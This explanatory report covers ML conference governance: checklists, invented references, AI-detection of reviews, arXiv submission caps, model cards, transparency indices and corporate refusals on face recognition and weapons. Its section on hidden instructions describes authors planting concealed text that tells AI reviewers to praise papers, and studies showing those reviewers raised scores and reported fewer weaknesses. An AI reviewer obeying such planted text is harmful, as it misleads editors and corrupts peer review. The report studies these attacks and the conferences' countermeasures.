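No one has the job of verifying every checklist answer. Reviewers can see the checklist and may use it, but they have limited time to judge the whole paper. Ethics reviewers in 2021 found that the checklist's pointers were not enough, and they often had to read the full paper to tell whether its authors had dealt with a problem.

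Software might do some of this work. *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial in which a language model compared 234 papers, volunteered by their authors, with their checklists. NeurIPS concluded that the assistant could help authors make their work more rigorous but should not replace human review. The trial helped volunteers before they submitted their papers, and did not test whether the assistant could audit authors who don't want to be checked.

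The written rules on ethics have become firmer. Reviewers should now request an ethics review only for concerns that would justify rejection if they proved correct. Penalties for violating the Code of Ethics include revoking a paper's published status, which would partly answer the complaint by Schaeffer and colleagues that conferences cannot remove a flawed paper. Under the code, authors should also document their data and models in standard templates such as model cards.

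### Hidden instructions and invented references

The older rules were not designed to handle language models. Authors can use them to write papers, reviewers can use them to write reviews, and each side can try to exploit the other.

*Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (July 2025) identified concealed instructions to AI reviewers in 18 papers on arXiv, the website where researchers post papers before peer review. Authors typically hid the instructions in white or tiny print. Ten papers demanded a positive review, three told the model to recommend acceptance and two did both. The other three listed strengths for the review to praise.

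*The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) cites controlled studies in which hidden instructions led AI reviewers to give papers higher scores and report fewer weaknesses. Rewriting papers without changing their scientific content also raised AI reviewers' scores, by 0.45 points on average in one study. NeurIPS now bans hidden instructions, but its handbook calls writing to please an AI reviewer a grey zone. Such writing would be hard to ban because authors also rewrite papers to please human readers.

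Language models also cite papers that don't exist, and conferences initially disagreed about how serious this was. A critical blog post with a sarcastic title, *machine learning research is not serious research* (2026), quotes a reply from NeurIPS saying that even if 1.1% of papers had incorrect references because of language models, their content was "not necessarily invalidated". For example, an author might have asked a model to format a real reference and received a garbled one.

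This is a reasonable point about any single paper, but a false reference also suggests that the authors did not check their text, and it can spread when others copy it. ACL, a leading conference on language technology, was much stricter. ACL (2026) found non-existent references in over 100 papers that it had already accepted, and rejected all of those papers, although some authors may have booked their travel. Software flagged suspicious references, and people then confirmed that the works did not exist.

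ICLR also rejected every paper in which it confirmed an invented reference. Its software wrongly flagged many references, such as foreign titles translated into English, so at least three people looked at each suspected paper. ICLR (2026) rejected 779 of 19,525 submissions for breaking its rules but does not report how many of these had invented references.

### Undisclosed AI writing

ICLR let authors and reviewers use language models if they disclosed it and took responsibility for the result. Pangram Labs, which makes software for detecting AI writing, classified 21% of the reviews (roughly 16,000) and 1% of the papers as fully AI-generated, according to Nature's *Major AI conference flooded with peer reviews written fully by AI*.

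ICLR responded by announcing that it would reject papers with extensive undisclosed AI use and could reject the papers of reviewers who posted very poor reviews. In practice it was more cautious, running two detectors on all the reviews and telling area chairs, who oversee the reviewers, which reviews both detectors had labelled entirely AI-written. Repeat offenders would lose their place as reviewers. ICLR explained that detectors make mistakes, and that it did not want to punish people with sound judgement who had used AI only to improve their writing.

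ICML used hidden instructions to make language models put two set phrases into a review, so it did not have to judge style. Agarwal and colleagues chose the phrases for each paper from a list of 170,000, so a reviewer was very unlikely to write both by accident. They estimated the chance of even one false accusation among all the reviews at 1 in 10,000. Most of the models they tested followed the instructions more than 80% of the time.

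The NeurIPS (2026) track for position papers, which argue for a point of view, had a stricter rule. Authors could use AI only for copy-editing or similar minor changes, and had to declare how they had used it. The chairs ran Pangram's AI detector on all the submissions, rejected 178 (18.4%) and asked for proof that another 123 had complied. Authors could prove this with a version history that showed their ideas before and after the AI edits.

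On papers from a similar conference in 2022, before ChatGPT, the detector scored none as half or more AI-written. The chairs also tested it on ten text samples with different kinds of editing, and it did not flag uses they considered permissible. Ten samples are little evidence for decisions that affected 301 papers, though the chairs set high thresholds to limit mistakes.

### The cap on arXiv submissions

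Authors whose paper is rejected by a conference can still post it on arXiv, where volunteer moderators check that submissions are suitable but do not peer-review them. In autumn 2025, arXiv began to require that review articles and position papers in computer science pass peer review elsewhere first. According to The Decoder, arXiv had never officially accepted such papers, but moderators used to let them in at their discretion.

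In 2026 it added a penalty. CERN Courier (2026) reports that authors risk a year's suspension if a paper contains "incontrovertible evidence" that they did not check an AI model's output. Such evidence includes an invented reference or a leftover note from the model telling the author to fill in the real numbers. *Ban for Authors Submitting AI Content 'Welcome but Unenforceable'* cites a study that found nearly 150,000 invented references in papers posted on four preprint servers in 2025, and quotes an expert on research integrity who doubts that punishment can work on that scale.

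On 1 October 2026 arXiv, which had tried to judge submissions only by their content, also began limiting each person to two papers a month. Boboris (2026) explains in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* that arXiv set the cap because it received 40,363 submissions in September, up from 20,569 two years earlier, and these generated almost 9,000 requests for help. She calls the cap a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation.

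Unlike a checklist, a cap on submissions doesn't depend on honest answers, and it works without a detector, but it is crude. Avasthi (2026) objects that it ties the pace of science to how much time volunteer moderators have, and that a researcher who works quickly and carefully with AI faces the same limit as someone who posts junk. Even rejected submissions count towards the cap. The astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) points out that the limit applies to the person who submits a paper rather than to all its authors, so members of large teams can take turns submitting.

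### Did sanctions work better than disclosure?

| Conference in 2026 | Rule | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR, reviews | Disclose any AI use | Two AI-text detectors | Area chairs told about suspect reviews |
| ICML, reviews | No AI, for those who agreed | Hidden phrases | 795 reviews removed, 497 papers rejected |
| NeurIPS, position papers | AI only for minor editing, and declared | AI-text detector | 178 papers rejected, 123 questioned |
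| ACL, accepted papers | References must exist | Software, then people | Over 100 papers rejected |

The NeurIPS position-paper chairs concluded that authors' declarations of AI use were not enough, given how many papers appeared to break the rule. They rejected 22 papers partly because the authors had denied using AI or declared nothing, even though a detector scored at least half the text as AI-written.

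The threat of punishment did not stop people either. ICML's *LLM Policy* warned reviewers that their own papers could be rejected if they broke their agreement. The hidden phrases were publicly known for almost the whole review period, yet ICML still caught 506 people. NeurIPS gave a similar warning to people submitting position papers, and nearly a third of the papers were rejected or came under suspicion.

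ICML's 1% of reviews and ICLR's 21% measure different things. The detector at ICLR looked for AI-written prose in all reviews, whereas ICML's method caught only reviewers who had promised not to use AI and had pasted in a model's answer with little editing. ICML's tougher rule could account for part of the gap, but there is no way to tell how much.

ACL's sanctions clearly reduced the number of invented references in its proceedings, because the organisers removed the papers that had them. It is too early to know whether sanctions also deter people, since most authors and reviewers learned only in 2026 that conferences would carry out their threats. If ICML used an equally good trap in 2027 and caught far fewer reviewers, that would be good evidence of deterrence, though some may just get better at hiding their use of AI.

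Code sharing increased without sanctions, probably because authors benefit when other people use their code and because anyone can see whether a paper links to its code. Hiding AI use saves work and is hard to prove, so encouraging disclosure is less likely to succeed.

Conferences can punish an invented reference more easily than silence about misuse. Organisers can check whether a reference exists and reject the paper with little argument if it doesn't. Whether authors have thought enough about harm is a matter of judgement. When two NeurIPS committees read the same 882 papers, they agreed on only three that needed an ethics review. A strict penalty would therefore make a paper's acceptance depend heavily on which reviewers it got.

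## Do model cards and dataset documentation tell readers what they were meant to?

Conference rules apply to papers, but many users just download the dataset or model. In 2018, researchers proposed standard documents to accompany these downloads, with a datasheet for each dataset and a model card for each model. Most widely used models now have some kind of card, but developers often leave out the limitations, risks and training data that the documents were largely meant to describe.

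### What a datasheet asks

*Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) proposed that datasets come with a document like the sheet that lists an electronic component's operating limits and test results. It cited failures such as commercial programs that guessed gender almost perfectly for lighter-skinned men but were wrong for up to 33% of darker-skinned women. Amazon had also cancelled a hiring tool because it amplified the technology industry's gender bias.

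A datasheet has over fifty questions, according to *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022). They fall into seven groups:

| Group | What the makers should explain |
|---|---|
| Motivation | Why they made the dataset, and who paid for it |
| Composition | What it contains, including errors, offensive material and people whom others could identify |
| Collection | How they got the data, and whether the people in it knew, consented and can change their minds |
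| Preprocessing and labelling | What they removed, changed or labelled, and whether they kept the original |
| Uses | What the dataset is suitable and unsuitable for |
| Distribution | Who can have it, and under what licence |
| Maintenance | Who looks after it, and how they will tell users that a version is obsolete |

Honest answers to a datasheet's questions would have exposed much of what was wrong with MS-Celeb-1M. Microsoft didn't have the consent of the people pictured, and it later withdrew the dataset without notifying users. But Microsoft released MS-Celeb-1M two years before datasheets were proposed, so the case doesn't show whether they work.

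Gebru and colleagues worded the datasheet questions to discourage yes-or-no answers, which the NeurIPS checklist later allowed. They tried the questions on product teams at two large technology companies. The teams tended to avoid the legal and ethical questions when these had their own section, so the researchers spread them through the other sections. Dataset makers were supposed to read all the questions before collecting any data, when they could still change their plans.

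*Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* includes full datasheets for three popular datasets but uses a much shorter format for the rest, because full datasheets were impractical with limited resources. Gebru and colleagues also warned that a datasheet may expose an organisation to legal risk, which gives dataset makers the most reason to be vague about the questions readers most need answered.

### What a model card asks

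In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed a one- or two-page document for trained models. They wanted developers to test a model separately on different groups of people, and on combinations such as older women, because a good overall score can hide a serious failure. Companies had deployed biased face recognition systems before anyone exposed the problem.

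Suppose a model called CoughCheck analyses the sound of a cough and estimates whether the person needs an X-ray for tuberculosis. The table shows what each section of its model card should cover, with examples of a useful entry and an uninformative one.

| Section | What it should cover | Useful entry | Empty entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model details | Developer, date, version, type | "Version 2, June 2026, Lakeside Lab. Neural network." | "Advanced audio AI." |
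| Intended use | Purpose, users, unsuitable uses | "Helps nurses choose which adults to X-ray. Not for children." | "Cough analysis." |
| Factors | What could affect performance | "Sex, age, phone, background noise. We tested only sex." | "Results may vary." |
| Metrics | Measures used, and why | "Share of cases missed, since a missed patient can infect others." | "Standard metrics." |
| Evaluation data | Test data, and why the developer chose it | "300 men and 100 women with tuberculosis, 1,600 people without, from a clinic we did not train on." | "A separate test set." |
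| Training data | The same details, or at least the mix of groups | "9,000 coughs from two clinics, 78% from men." | "Proprietary data." |
| Quantitative analyses | Results for each group and combination | "Misses 12% of cases: 8% in men, 24% in women." | "Finds 88% of cases." |
| Ethical considerations | Sensitive data, possible harms, precautions | "A missed case may go untreated, so nurses should not use a negative result to rule out tuberculosis." | "Please use responsibly." |
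| Caveats and recommendations | Remaining gaps | "Not tested on smokers." | "More research is needed." |

Every entry in the empty card could be true, but a women's clinic would learn from it only that CoughCheck finds 88% of cases. The clinic would need the useful card to learn that CoughCheck misses about a quarter of cases in women. Both cards have all nine sections, so a study that only counted sections would score them equally.

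Mitchell and colleagues gave an example card for a smile detector trained on photographs of celebrities. When the detector labelled an older man as smiling, it was wrong much more often than for other groups. Under their proposal, a company can keep proprietary techniques secret, but if it can't describe its training data in full, it should at least give the basic mix of groups. They acknowledged that a card is only as reliable as the people who write it, and recommended outside audits as well.

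### Which sections developers leave out

*From Machine Learning Documentation to Requirements* (2025) reports that researchers have cited each proposal more than 2,000 times, and Hugging Face has adopted model cards for its platform. Liang, Rajani and colleagues studied that platform in *What's documented in AI?* (2024). In October 2022, 32,111 of its 74,970 models (43%) had a card. The models with cards accounted for 90.5% of downloads.

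| Section present | All 32,111 cards | Cards of the 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Of all models, including those without a card, only about 1 in 13 had a section on limitations. Popular models had this section more often, but most of their cards still lacked it.

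Liang and colleagues detected sections by searching for keywords, so CoughCheck's empty card would have passed. When they analysed the text itself, they found that evaluation sections tended to report results for a whole test set rather than for each group. Only 8.1% of the sections on uses mentioned misuse or unsuitable uses. *Model Cards Revisited* (2025) reports that three other studies of card content had not compared the cards with AI ethics guidelines.

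Model-building software apparently generated about 85% of the environmental sections. Automation makes measurements such as carbon emissions easier to report, but Gebru and colleagues advised against automating datasheets because they wanted dataset creators to think about the questions.

To test whether cards matter to users, Liang and colleagues added detailed ones to 42 popular models that had little or no documentation. Weekly downloads rose moderately compared with those of 92 similar models, but this doesn't show that people chose models better suited to their purpose. Each card took about 40 minutes to write, so lack of time is a poor excuse for not documenting what is already known about a model, though testing it on new groups takes far longer.

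A newer count suggests a similar imbalance. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 cards on Hugging Face and found that over 90% covered the model's design, evaluation measures and computing needs. About 60% covered unsuitable uses, and about 20% covered interpretability, or how people can understand why the model gives a particular output. These shares are higher than in the 2022 data, but the sample was small and deliberately varied, so it can't show that cards in general have improved.

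There is less evidence on datasheets. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) urges organisations not to register any training dataset without one, which suggests that not everyone writes them.

### From model cards to system cards

The developers of a smile detector can list its main uses on one page, but people use a chatbot for almost anything. A chatbot's behaviour also depends on filters and instructions that the company adds around the model. AI companies therefore began to publish much longer documents that cover safeguards and dangerous abilities as well as the model itself. These are often called system cards, though Google still calls its documents model cards.

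A longer format doesn't guarantee more information on every subject. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) compares two of OpenAI's system cards. The GPT-4 card described how staff and software detected misuse, and how the company warned, suspended or banned users. The 2025 o3 card included much less about enforcement.

System cards can still help outsiders hold a company to account. For example, critics might not have known about Claude Fable 5's hidden restriction on AI developers if Anthropic had not disclosed it in the system card.

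By late 2026, model cards were familiar enough that Free Systems' *Model Cards* turned those for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta models into trading cards. The project invites readers to compare safety evidence and find gaps in the reporting.

### Models released before their cards

Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro as its most capable model in late March 2025 but didn't publish a model card with it. Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card* (2025) reports that critics thought this broke promises the company had made to the US government and at an international summit. Transformer's *Google breaks its promises* points out that, without the card, outsiders couldn't tell whether Google had tested the model's safety at all.

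Google published a six-page model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro on 16 April 2025, about three weeks after the launch. Gülen (2025) reports in *Experts say Gemini 2.5 safety report is too thin* that Google publishes technical reports only for models it considers past the experimental stage, and keeps some safety findings for a separate audit. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) promised a detailed report once the 2.5 series was generally available, and further reports on dangerous capabilities.

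Google had some reason to wait, since test results can go out of date if a model is still changing. But the public could already use this model, and calling it a preview did not make it safer. In August 2025, British lawmakers called the delay "a troubling breach of trust" in a letter quoted in Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025).

Google also told Fortune that it would publish a fuller safety report "once per model family". In Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro model card published*, a governance expert warned that this policy might leave out versions adapted for tasks such as coding, which can behave very differently from the original. Meta's card for Llama 4, released the same month, was about as short as Google's. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) notes that Meta published no technical report for that model.

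Anthropic published a system card even for Claude Mythos Preview, which it did not sell to the public. Google now keeps its cards on a single page, Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, so a missing card should be easier to notice.

### Scoring what companies disclose

The Foundation Model Transparency Index covers much more than model cards. Researchers from Stanford and other universities score companies on what they disclose about their main general-purpose model, using 100 yes-or-no indicators worth one point each. In the 2025 edition, 34 indicators concern what went into the model, such as data and computing power, 30 concern the model itself, and 36 concern how people use it and what the company does about harm.

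Two researchers score each indicator separately and then settle any disagreements. In 2025, they initially agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 decisions. Companies can challenge their scores or supply more information, which raised the average score by almost 10 points that year. Companies earn points for disclosing their practices, whether or not those practices are good. They can even earn a point by naming a supplier that holds the information.

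| Edition | Companies | Average | Range | Where the information came from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 12–54 | Researchers' searches |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 33–85 | Companies' own reports |
| December 2025 | 13 | 40.7 | 14–95 | Seven companies' reports, researchers' searches for the other six |

IBM scored 95 in 2025, the highest score in any edition, and the software company Writer came second with 72. Anthropic (46), Google (41) and OpenAI (35) were in the middle, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney each scored 14.

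Companies were much more open about their models' capabilities than about their risks. Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of their model's capabilities. Only four tested for risks before release and published the results when the model came out. Wan and colleagues suggest this is because good capability scores attract customers, whereas evidence of risks could be used in lawsuits. No company disclosed how far its test questions overlapped with its training data, so readers can't tell how much of a good score might come from memorization.

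### Why the average fell in 2025

The average fell by 17 points between 2024 and 2025, but most of the fall came from a change in which companies the Index covered. The published scores allow a rough breakdown:

| Change between the editions | Effect on the average |
|---|---|
| Five companies left, with an average of about 63 in 2024 | −2.6 |
| Nine companies stayed, and their average fell from 55.3 to 49.2 | −6.1 |
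| Four companies joined, with an average of 21.5 | −8.5 |
| Total | −17.2 |

The new companies were Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI. Without them, the average would have been 49.

Even the six-point fall among the nine remaining companies reflects changes to the indicators as well as secrecy. The researchers replaced 55 of the 100 indicators, altered 36 and kept nine unchanged. Some indicators became stricter. For example, companies had previously earned a point for a vague description of a model's abilities, but now had to list the abilities they had specifically trained for. The published averages do not show how much of the fall came from these changes.

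Scores also depended on who wrote the reports. Anthropic and Mistral wrote their own in 2024, but the researchers had to compile the two companies' 2025 reports and may have missed things the companies would have included. The seven companies that wrote their own reports in both years lost only about two points on average.

The average changed little, but some companies' scores changed a lot. IBM rose from 64 to 95 and Writer from 56 to 72, while Meta fell from 60 to 31 and OpenAI from 49 to 35. Mistral, one of the two companies that stopped writing their own reports, fell from 55 to 18, partly because the Index scored an open-weight Mistral model in 2024 and a closed one in 2025.

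Some companies did disclose less than before. OpenAI no longer named the company that provided its computing power, and AI21 Labs no longer gave the size of its training data. Meta still gave the type of chip it used, but not the number. These cases are better evidence of growing secrecy than the overall average is.

*The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) attributes much of the 21-point rise from 2023 to 2024 to its new method. Companies filled in reports for the first time, and on average each revealed previously unpublished information relevant to 16.6 indicators. Readers gained from this, but the gain depended on companies' willingness to take part. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) says that 74% of the companies the researchers contacted agreed to submit reports in 2024, but only 30% did in 2025.

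No 2026 edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index appears to have come out by early December. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2026) is a journal publication of the 2025 edition. Other evidence suggests that the main gaps remain. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none provided the training data information required by the standard definition of open-source AI. In *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, Ritchie (2026) was still asking companies in December to publish how much computing power they used to train each model.

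### When is secrecy justified?

The model card format has reached "complied with" on the five-step scale, at least for widely used models, but the content has not, because developers often leave out limitations and results for different groups. Rating the cards "effective" would require evidence that they help people choose models better or reduce harm, and neither the counts nor the Index measures that.

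Companies argue that some omissions are deliberate and reasonable. Wan and colleagues report that Anthropic declined to disclose information on 27 indicators, calling it proprietary. Google argued more specifically that details of its training data could help attackers plant harmful material in it, and that figures for computing power, combined with other details, could help competitors or criminals work out how it builds its models.

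These concerns are real, because a rival could learn from a precise recipe and an attacker from a detailed plan of a company's defences. IBM's score of 95 shows that a company can disclose almost everything the Index covers, but this only partly answers the concerns. IBM estimates that its model cost about $10 million to build, and a company with a far more expensive model may have more to lose.

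The security argument is weaker when the disclosure can be general. Eight of the 13 companies, including Anthropic and Google, described how they protect their model's weights from theft in enough detail to earn the point. Wan and colleagues think disclosing this much weakens security little, if at all. Companies could similarly publish a broad summary of their training data and let outside auditors inspect the rest. Copyright lawsuits give them another reason to keep quiet about their data, but this secrecy protects the companies rather than the public.

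Companies have the weakest case for withholding the information that model cards were designed to provide. A company can report that its model fails more often for women, or is unsuitable for medical advice, without revealing how it built the model. Mitchell and colleagues had already exempted trade secrets in 2018, so trade secrecy doesn't explain why most cards on Hugging Face had no section on limitations.

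## When researchers and companies refused to build something, did the refusal hold?

Since 2018, some researchers and companies have refused to build, sell or publish certain things, including face recognition for the police, AI for weapons, and programs that are supposed to tell from a person's face whether they are a criminal. Several of these refusals were still in force in late 2026, though they were often narrower than the first announcement suggested, and customers could usually buy similar technology elsewhere. Google ended its refusal to develop AI for weapons in 2025.

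A researcher's pledge covers only their own work, and usually nobody checks whether they keep it. A company's policy covers all its staff and sales, but the company can rewrite it. A publisher rarely reverses its rejection of a paper, but the rejection applies only to that paper.

### The audit that named three companies

The face recognition bans of 2020 followed an audit of a related technology. In 2017 Microsoft, IBM and Megvii, the Chinese company behind Face++, sold programs that classify faces as male or female. Most of the faces in two existing test collections were lighter-skinned. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested these programs on photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, 46% of them darker-skinned. A dermatologist made the final decision on each person's skin type.

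*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018 and added Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not named. The first four columns of figures show 2017 error rates in percent. The gap is the difference, in percentage points, between a program's error rates for its worst and best groups.

| Company | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men | Gap, 2017 | Gap, 2018 |
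|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 | 34 | 17 |
| Megvii | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 | 34 | 4 |
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 | 21 | 2 |
| Amazon | – | – | – | – | – | 31 |
| Kairos | – | – | – | – | – | 23 |

Darker-skinned women made up 21% of the people in the photographs but accounted for 61% to 72% of the errors. *Gender Shades* also reports results for South Africa alone, where the photographs were consistently good, to check whether poor photographs from some other African parliaments explained this. All three programs still did worst on darker-skinned women.

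The auditors sent the companies their results in December 2017, about two months before publication, and all three released better versions within seven months. Nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos in 2017, so they may have been improving too. But IBM and Microsoft both mentioned the audit when they announced their updates, so naming them probably helped.

This correction reached "effective" on the five-step scale because someone measured the errors before and after, but it covered only one task. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 programs and found that many, when checking whether two photographs showed the same person, wrongly matched Asian and African American faces 10 to 100 times as often as white ones. IBM's attempt to make its programs work for more people also created a new problem, because it compiled a dataset of faces from Flickr without the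 users' agreement. The people in the face datasets that other makers later withdrew had not agreed either.

### What IBM, Amazon and Microsoft promised in 2020

A more accurate program can also make surveillance easier, so many critics wanted companies to stop selling face recognition to the police. In May 2020 a Minneapolis police officer killed George Floyd, a Black man, during an arrest. During the protests that followed, three companies announced limits on their face recognition products within days of each other.

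| Company | Decision in June 2020 | How long |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | No more general-purpose face recognition or analysis software | No end date |
| Amazon | No police use of its face recognition, with exceptions for groups that look for trafficking victims and missing children | One year |
| Microsoft | No police use of its face recognition | Until a US federal law regulates the technology |

IBM's decision looked the most sweeping. *IBM pulls out of facial recognition, fearing racial profiling and mass surveillance* (Meyer, 2020) quotes a letter to Congress in which IBM's chief executive opposed anyone's use of the technology for those purposes. But ASIS International's *IBM Discontinues Facial Recognition Business to Advance Racial Equality* notes that IBM would keep supporting existing clients. IBM had also ruled out only "general purpose" systems, which left room for custom work. In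 2023 The Verge reported that IBM had agreed to build a system for Britain's Home Office that would match faces and fingerprints for police and immigration officers. IBM replied that the system was neither general-purpose nor a tool for mass surveillance. The contract may fit the 2020 wording, but few people who read the letter then would have expected it.

Amazon extended its ban "until further notice" in May 2021, according to Reuters' *Amazon extends moratorium on police use of facial recognition software* (2021). The original announcement, quoted by Computer Weekly, covered "police use of Amazon's facial-recognition technology", but by 2022 Amazon was telling shareholders that the ban applied to one feature of its Rekognition software, face comparison, when police departments used it in criminal investigations.

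This wording matters because Rekognition has other uses and customers. In January 2024 a US government inventory listed the FBI as a user. The FBI may not have been comparing faces, since Rekognition can also find objects and text in pictures, which Amazon's later wording would allow. In a British lawsuit, a former employee alleged that Amazon had sold face recognition to the British police. Amazon said it had kept its word (Biometric Update's *AWS says it's keeping its word on cops' use of Rekognition*).

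Microsoft tied its refusal to an event outside its control, which makes the refusal harder to abandon quietly. The same Biometric Update article, from June 2024, still listed Microsoft among the companies with a ban. Kimery (2026), in *US lawmakers revive broader federal biometric surveillance moratorium*, reports that in September 2026 members of Congress were reviving a bill that would require explicit permission from Congress for federal biometric systems. Microsoft's condition therefore appears to be unmet.

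### Did the police go without?

Police forces had little trouble finding other suppliers. Pisani reported for the Associated Press in 2021 that most departments bought face recognition from lesser-known firms anyway. One such firm is Clearview AI, whose software the US Bureau of Indian Affairs was already using before it published a notice seeking six accounts for missing-person cases (Kimery, 2026, *Clearview AI operational at BIA months before new facial recognition procurement*). Government agencies also share their own tools. In June 2026, Anderson described federal plans to give local police the face recognition that immigration agents use (*Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app*).

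Amazon also kept customers whose use of face recognition troubles the same critics. In November 2026 The Guardian reported that Israel's army had moved 3.5 million photographs of Palestinians to Amazon's cloud in early 2024 for face recognition (Hürriyet Daily News' *Israeli army uploads Palestinian photos to Amazon for facial recognition*). According to The Jerusalem Post's *IDF uploaded 3.5 million Palestinian photos to Amazon servers, report claims*, alleged army documents show that the analysis used Amazon's own technology. The ban covers police departments, so it would not apply to an army.

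A shareholder resolution published by the faith-based advocacy group IPJC (2026) says that Ring, Amazon's doorbell-camera company, has announced face recognition while maintaining extensive partnerships with the police. Another investor had asked Amazon's board to report where its sales to Israel's army and the US Department of Homeland Security conflicted with its AI policies. Bloomberg Government's *Amazon to Block Investor Vote on AI Services for Israel, DHS* (2026) reports that Amazon planned to keep that proposal from a vote.

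Opponents can argue that the bans mainly removed well-known suppliers, whose products outsiders had audited, and left the police with obscure ones. Amazon had earlier argued that outlawing new technology because some people might abuse it would leave society worse off, and the exceptions for finding missing children imply that a total ban would do some harm. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) welcomed Amazon's extension but argued that, because many other companies sell the technology, lawmakers should end all police use of it.

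Both sides are right that a few companies could not keep the technology from the police by refusing to sell it. The record doesn't show that the refusals made policing worse, since these three companies were not the main suppliers. The bans have lasted six years in some form, though Amazon's compliance is disputed. There is no good evidence that they reduced harm.

### Google leaves Project Maven, then drops its weapons pledge

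In 2017 the US Defense Department began Project Maven, which used AI to pick out people and objects in drone footage. Google supplied part of the technology. In spring 2018 more than 3,000 of its employees signed a letter asking the company to leave the project and promise never to build technology for war, and some resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract.

That June, Google published a set of AI principles. *If you don't like Google's AI principles… well, it has others* (Bicheno, 2025) describes them as an apparent response to the employee revolt. A passage headed "AI applications we will not pursue" ruled out weapons and surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms". Google said it would still work with armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity and training.

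The protest turned a decision about one contract into a company-wide policy, which is more than most staff protests achieve. But the Pentagon continued Maven with other contractors, including Palantir.

Google dropped its pledge not to use AI for weapons on 4 February 2025. According to Jersey Evening Post's *Google drops pledge on not using AI for weapons* (2025), the company now promises "appropriate human oversight" and respect for "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights". EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, objects in *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025) that the new language is vague enough to allow weapons and surveillance work. Employees and journalists could tell what would breach the old pledge, but under the new principles Google could take on a weapons project and argue that it had enough oversight.

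James Manyika, a Google senior vice president, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, wrote in a blog post that AI had changed rapidly since 2018 and argued that democracies should lead its development. A spokesperson pointed to the passage about democracies when asked about the removal of language on weapons from Google's public AI principles (Bloomberg Law's *Google Removes Language on Weapons From Public AI Principles* (2025)).

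AFP's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) stresses that Google dropped the pledge just weeks into Donald Trump's presidency. But the market had changed too. OpenAI, for example, had dropped a general ban on military use from its terms in January 2024. It is hard to say which mattered more to Google, and either would have made the pledge harder to keep.

Some people thought from the start that the refusal was a mistake. Robert Work, who set up Maven as deputy secretary of defense, complained that Google's staff worried about the lives their work might take but ignored those it might save. Better image analysis could help soldiers avoid shooting at civilians. Employees could reply that they had no say in how the military would use the analysis. Work's argument is strongest for tasks like image analysis, where greater accuracy might reduce mistakes, and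 weaker for surveillance that violates international norms, which Google also stopped ruling out.

### A pledge and a boycott by researchers

In July 2018, a month after Google published its principles, the non-profit Future of Life Institute presented a pledge against lethal autonomous weapons, which choose and attack people without a human decision. More than 2,400 individuals and about 160 organisations, including Hassabis and DeepMind, promised not to help develop, make, trade or use them.

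Hassabis did not necessarily break this pledge in 2025. Google could build many kinds of weapons that leave the decision to kill to a person, and allowing weapons work does not prove that it builds autonomous ones. But the case shows that a personal pledge does little to limit an employer, even when its signer runs the company's AI laboratory.

In April 2018 more than 50 researchers, organised by Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales, announced a boycott of KAIST, a leading South Korean university that had opened a centre for military AI with the arms manufacturer Hanwha Systems. They said they would not work with anyone at KAIST until it promised not to develop autonomous weapons without meaningful human control. KAIST's president gave that assurance, and Walsh called off the boycott within days.

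The boycotters had leverage over KAIST because universities depend on foreign visitors and joint research. But they accepted a promise not to develop autonomous weapons, without requiring KAIST to close its defence research centre or allow inspections. KAIST also denied ever having planned to develop such weapons. If that was true, the boycott may have changed only what the university said in public.

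### Anthropic's two limits and the Pentagon

In 2026 Anthropic faced much stronger pressure over its refusal to let the US military use its model Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that kill without human control. It was willing to allow other military uses, but the Pentagon demanded that it permit every lawful use (Open Magazine's *The Claude War*). When Anthropic refused, it lost a $200 million contract, and the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk, which also threatened its business with military contractors. Anthropic sued in March.

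According to *Judge Blocks Pentagon Blacklist of Anthropic Over AI Use* (Mills, 2026), the Pentagon's practical objection was that Anthropic's limits made operations unacceptably uncertain. If analysts used Claude to sort intercepted messages during a crisis and some of the messages came from Americans, officers would need to know in advance whether Anthropic would count this as mass surveillance. Another argument for the Pentagon's position is that elected governments should decide what their armed forces may do. The argument for Anthropic is that laws can lag behind what AI makes possible, and that a supplier doesn't have to sell a product for a use it considers unsafe.

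On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, of the federal court in Northern California, ruled that Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk was unlawful retaliation (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). Under the ruling, the Pentagon could still choose another supplier, but it could not order other agencies to cut ties with Anthropic or stop contractors from doing unrelated business with the company (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*).

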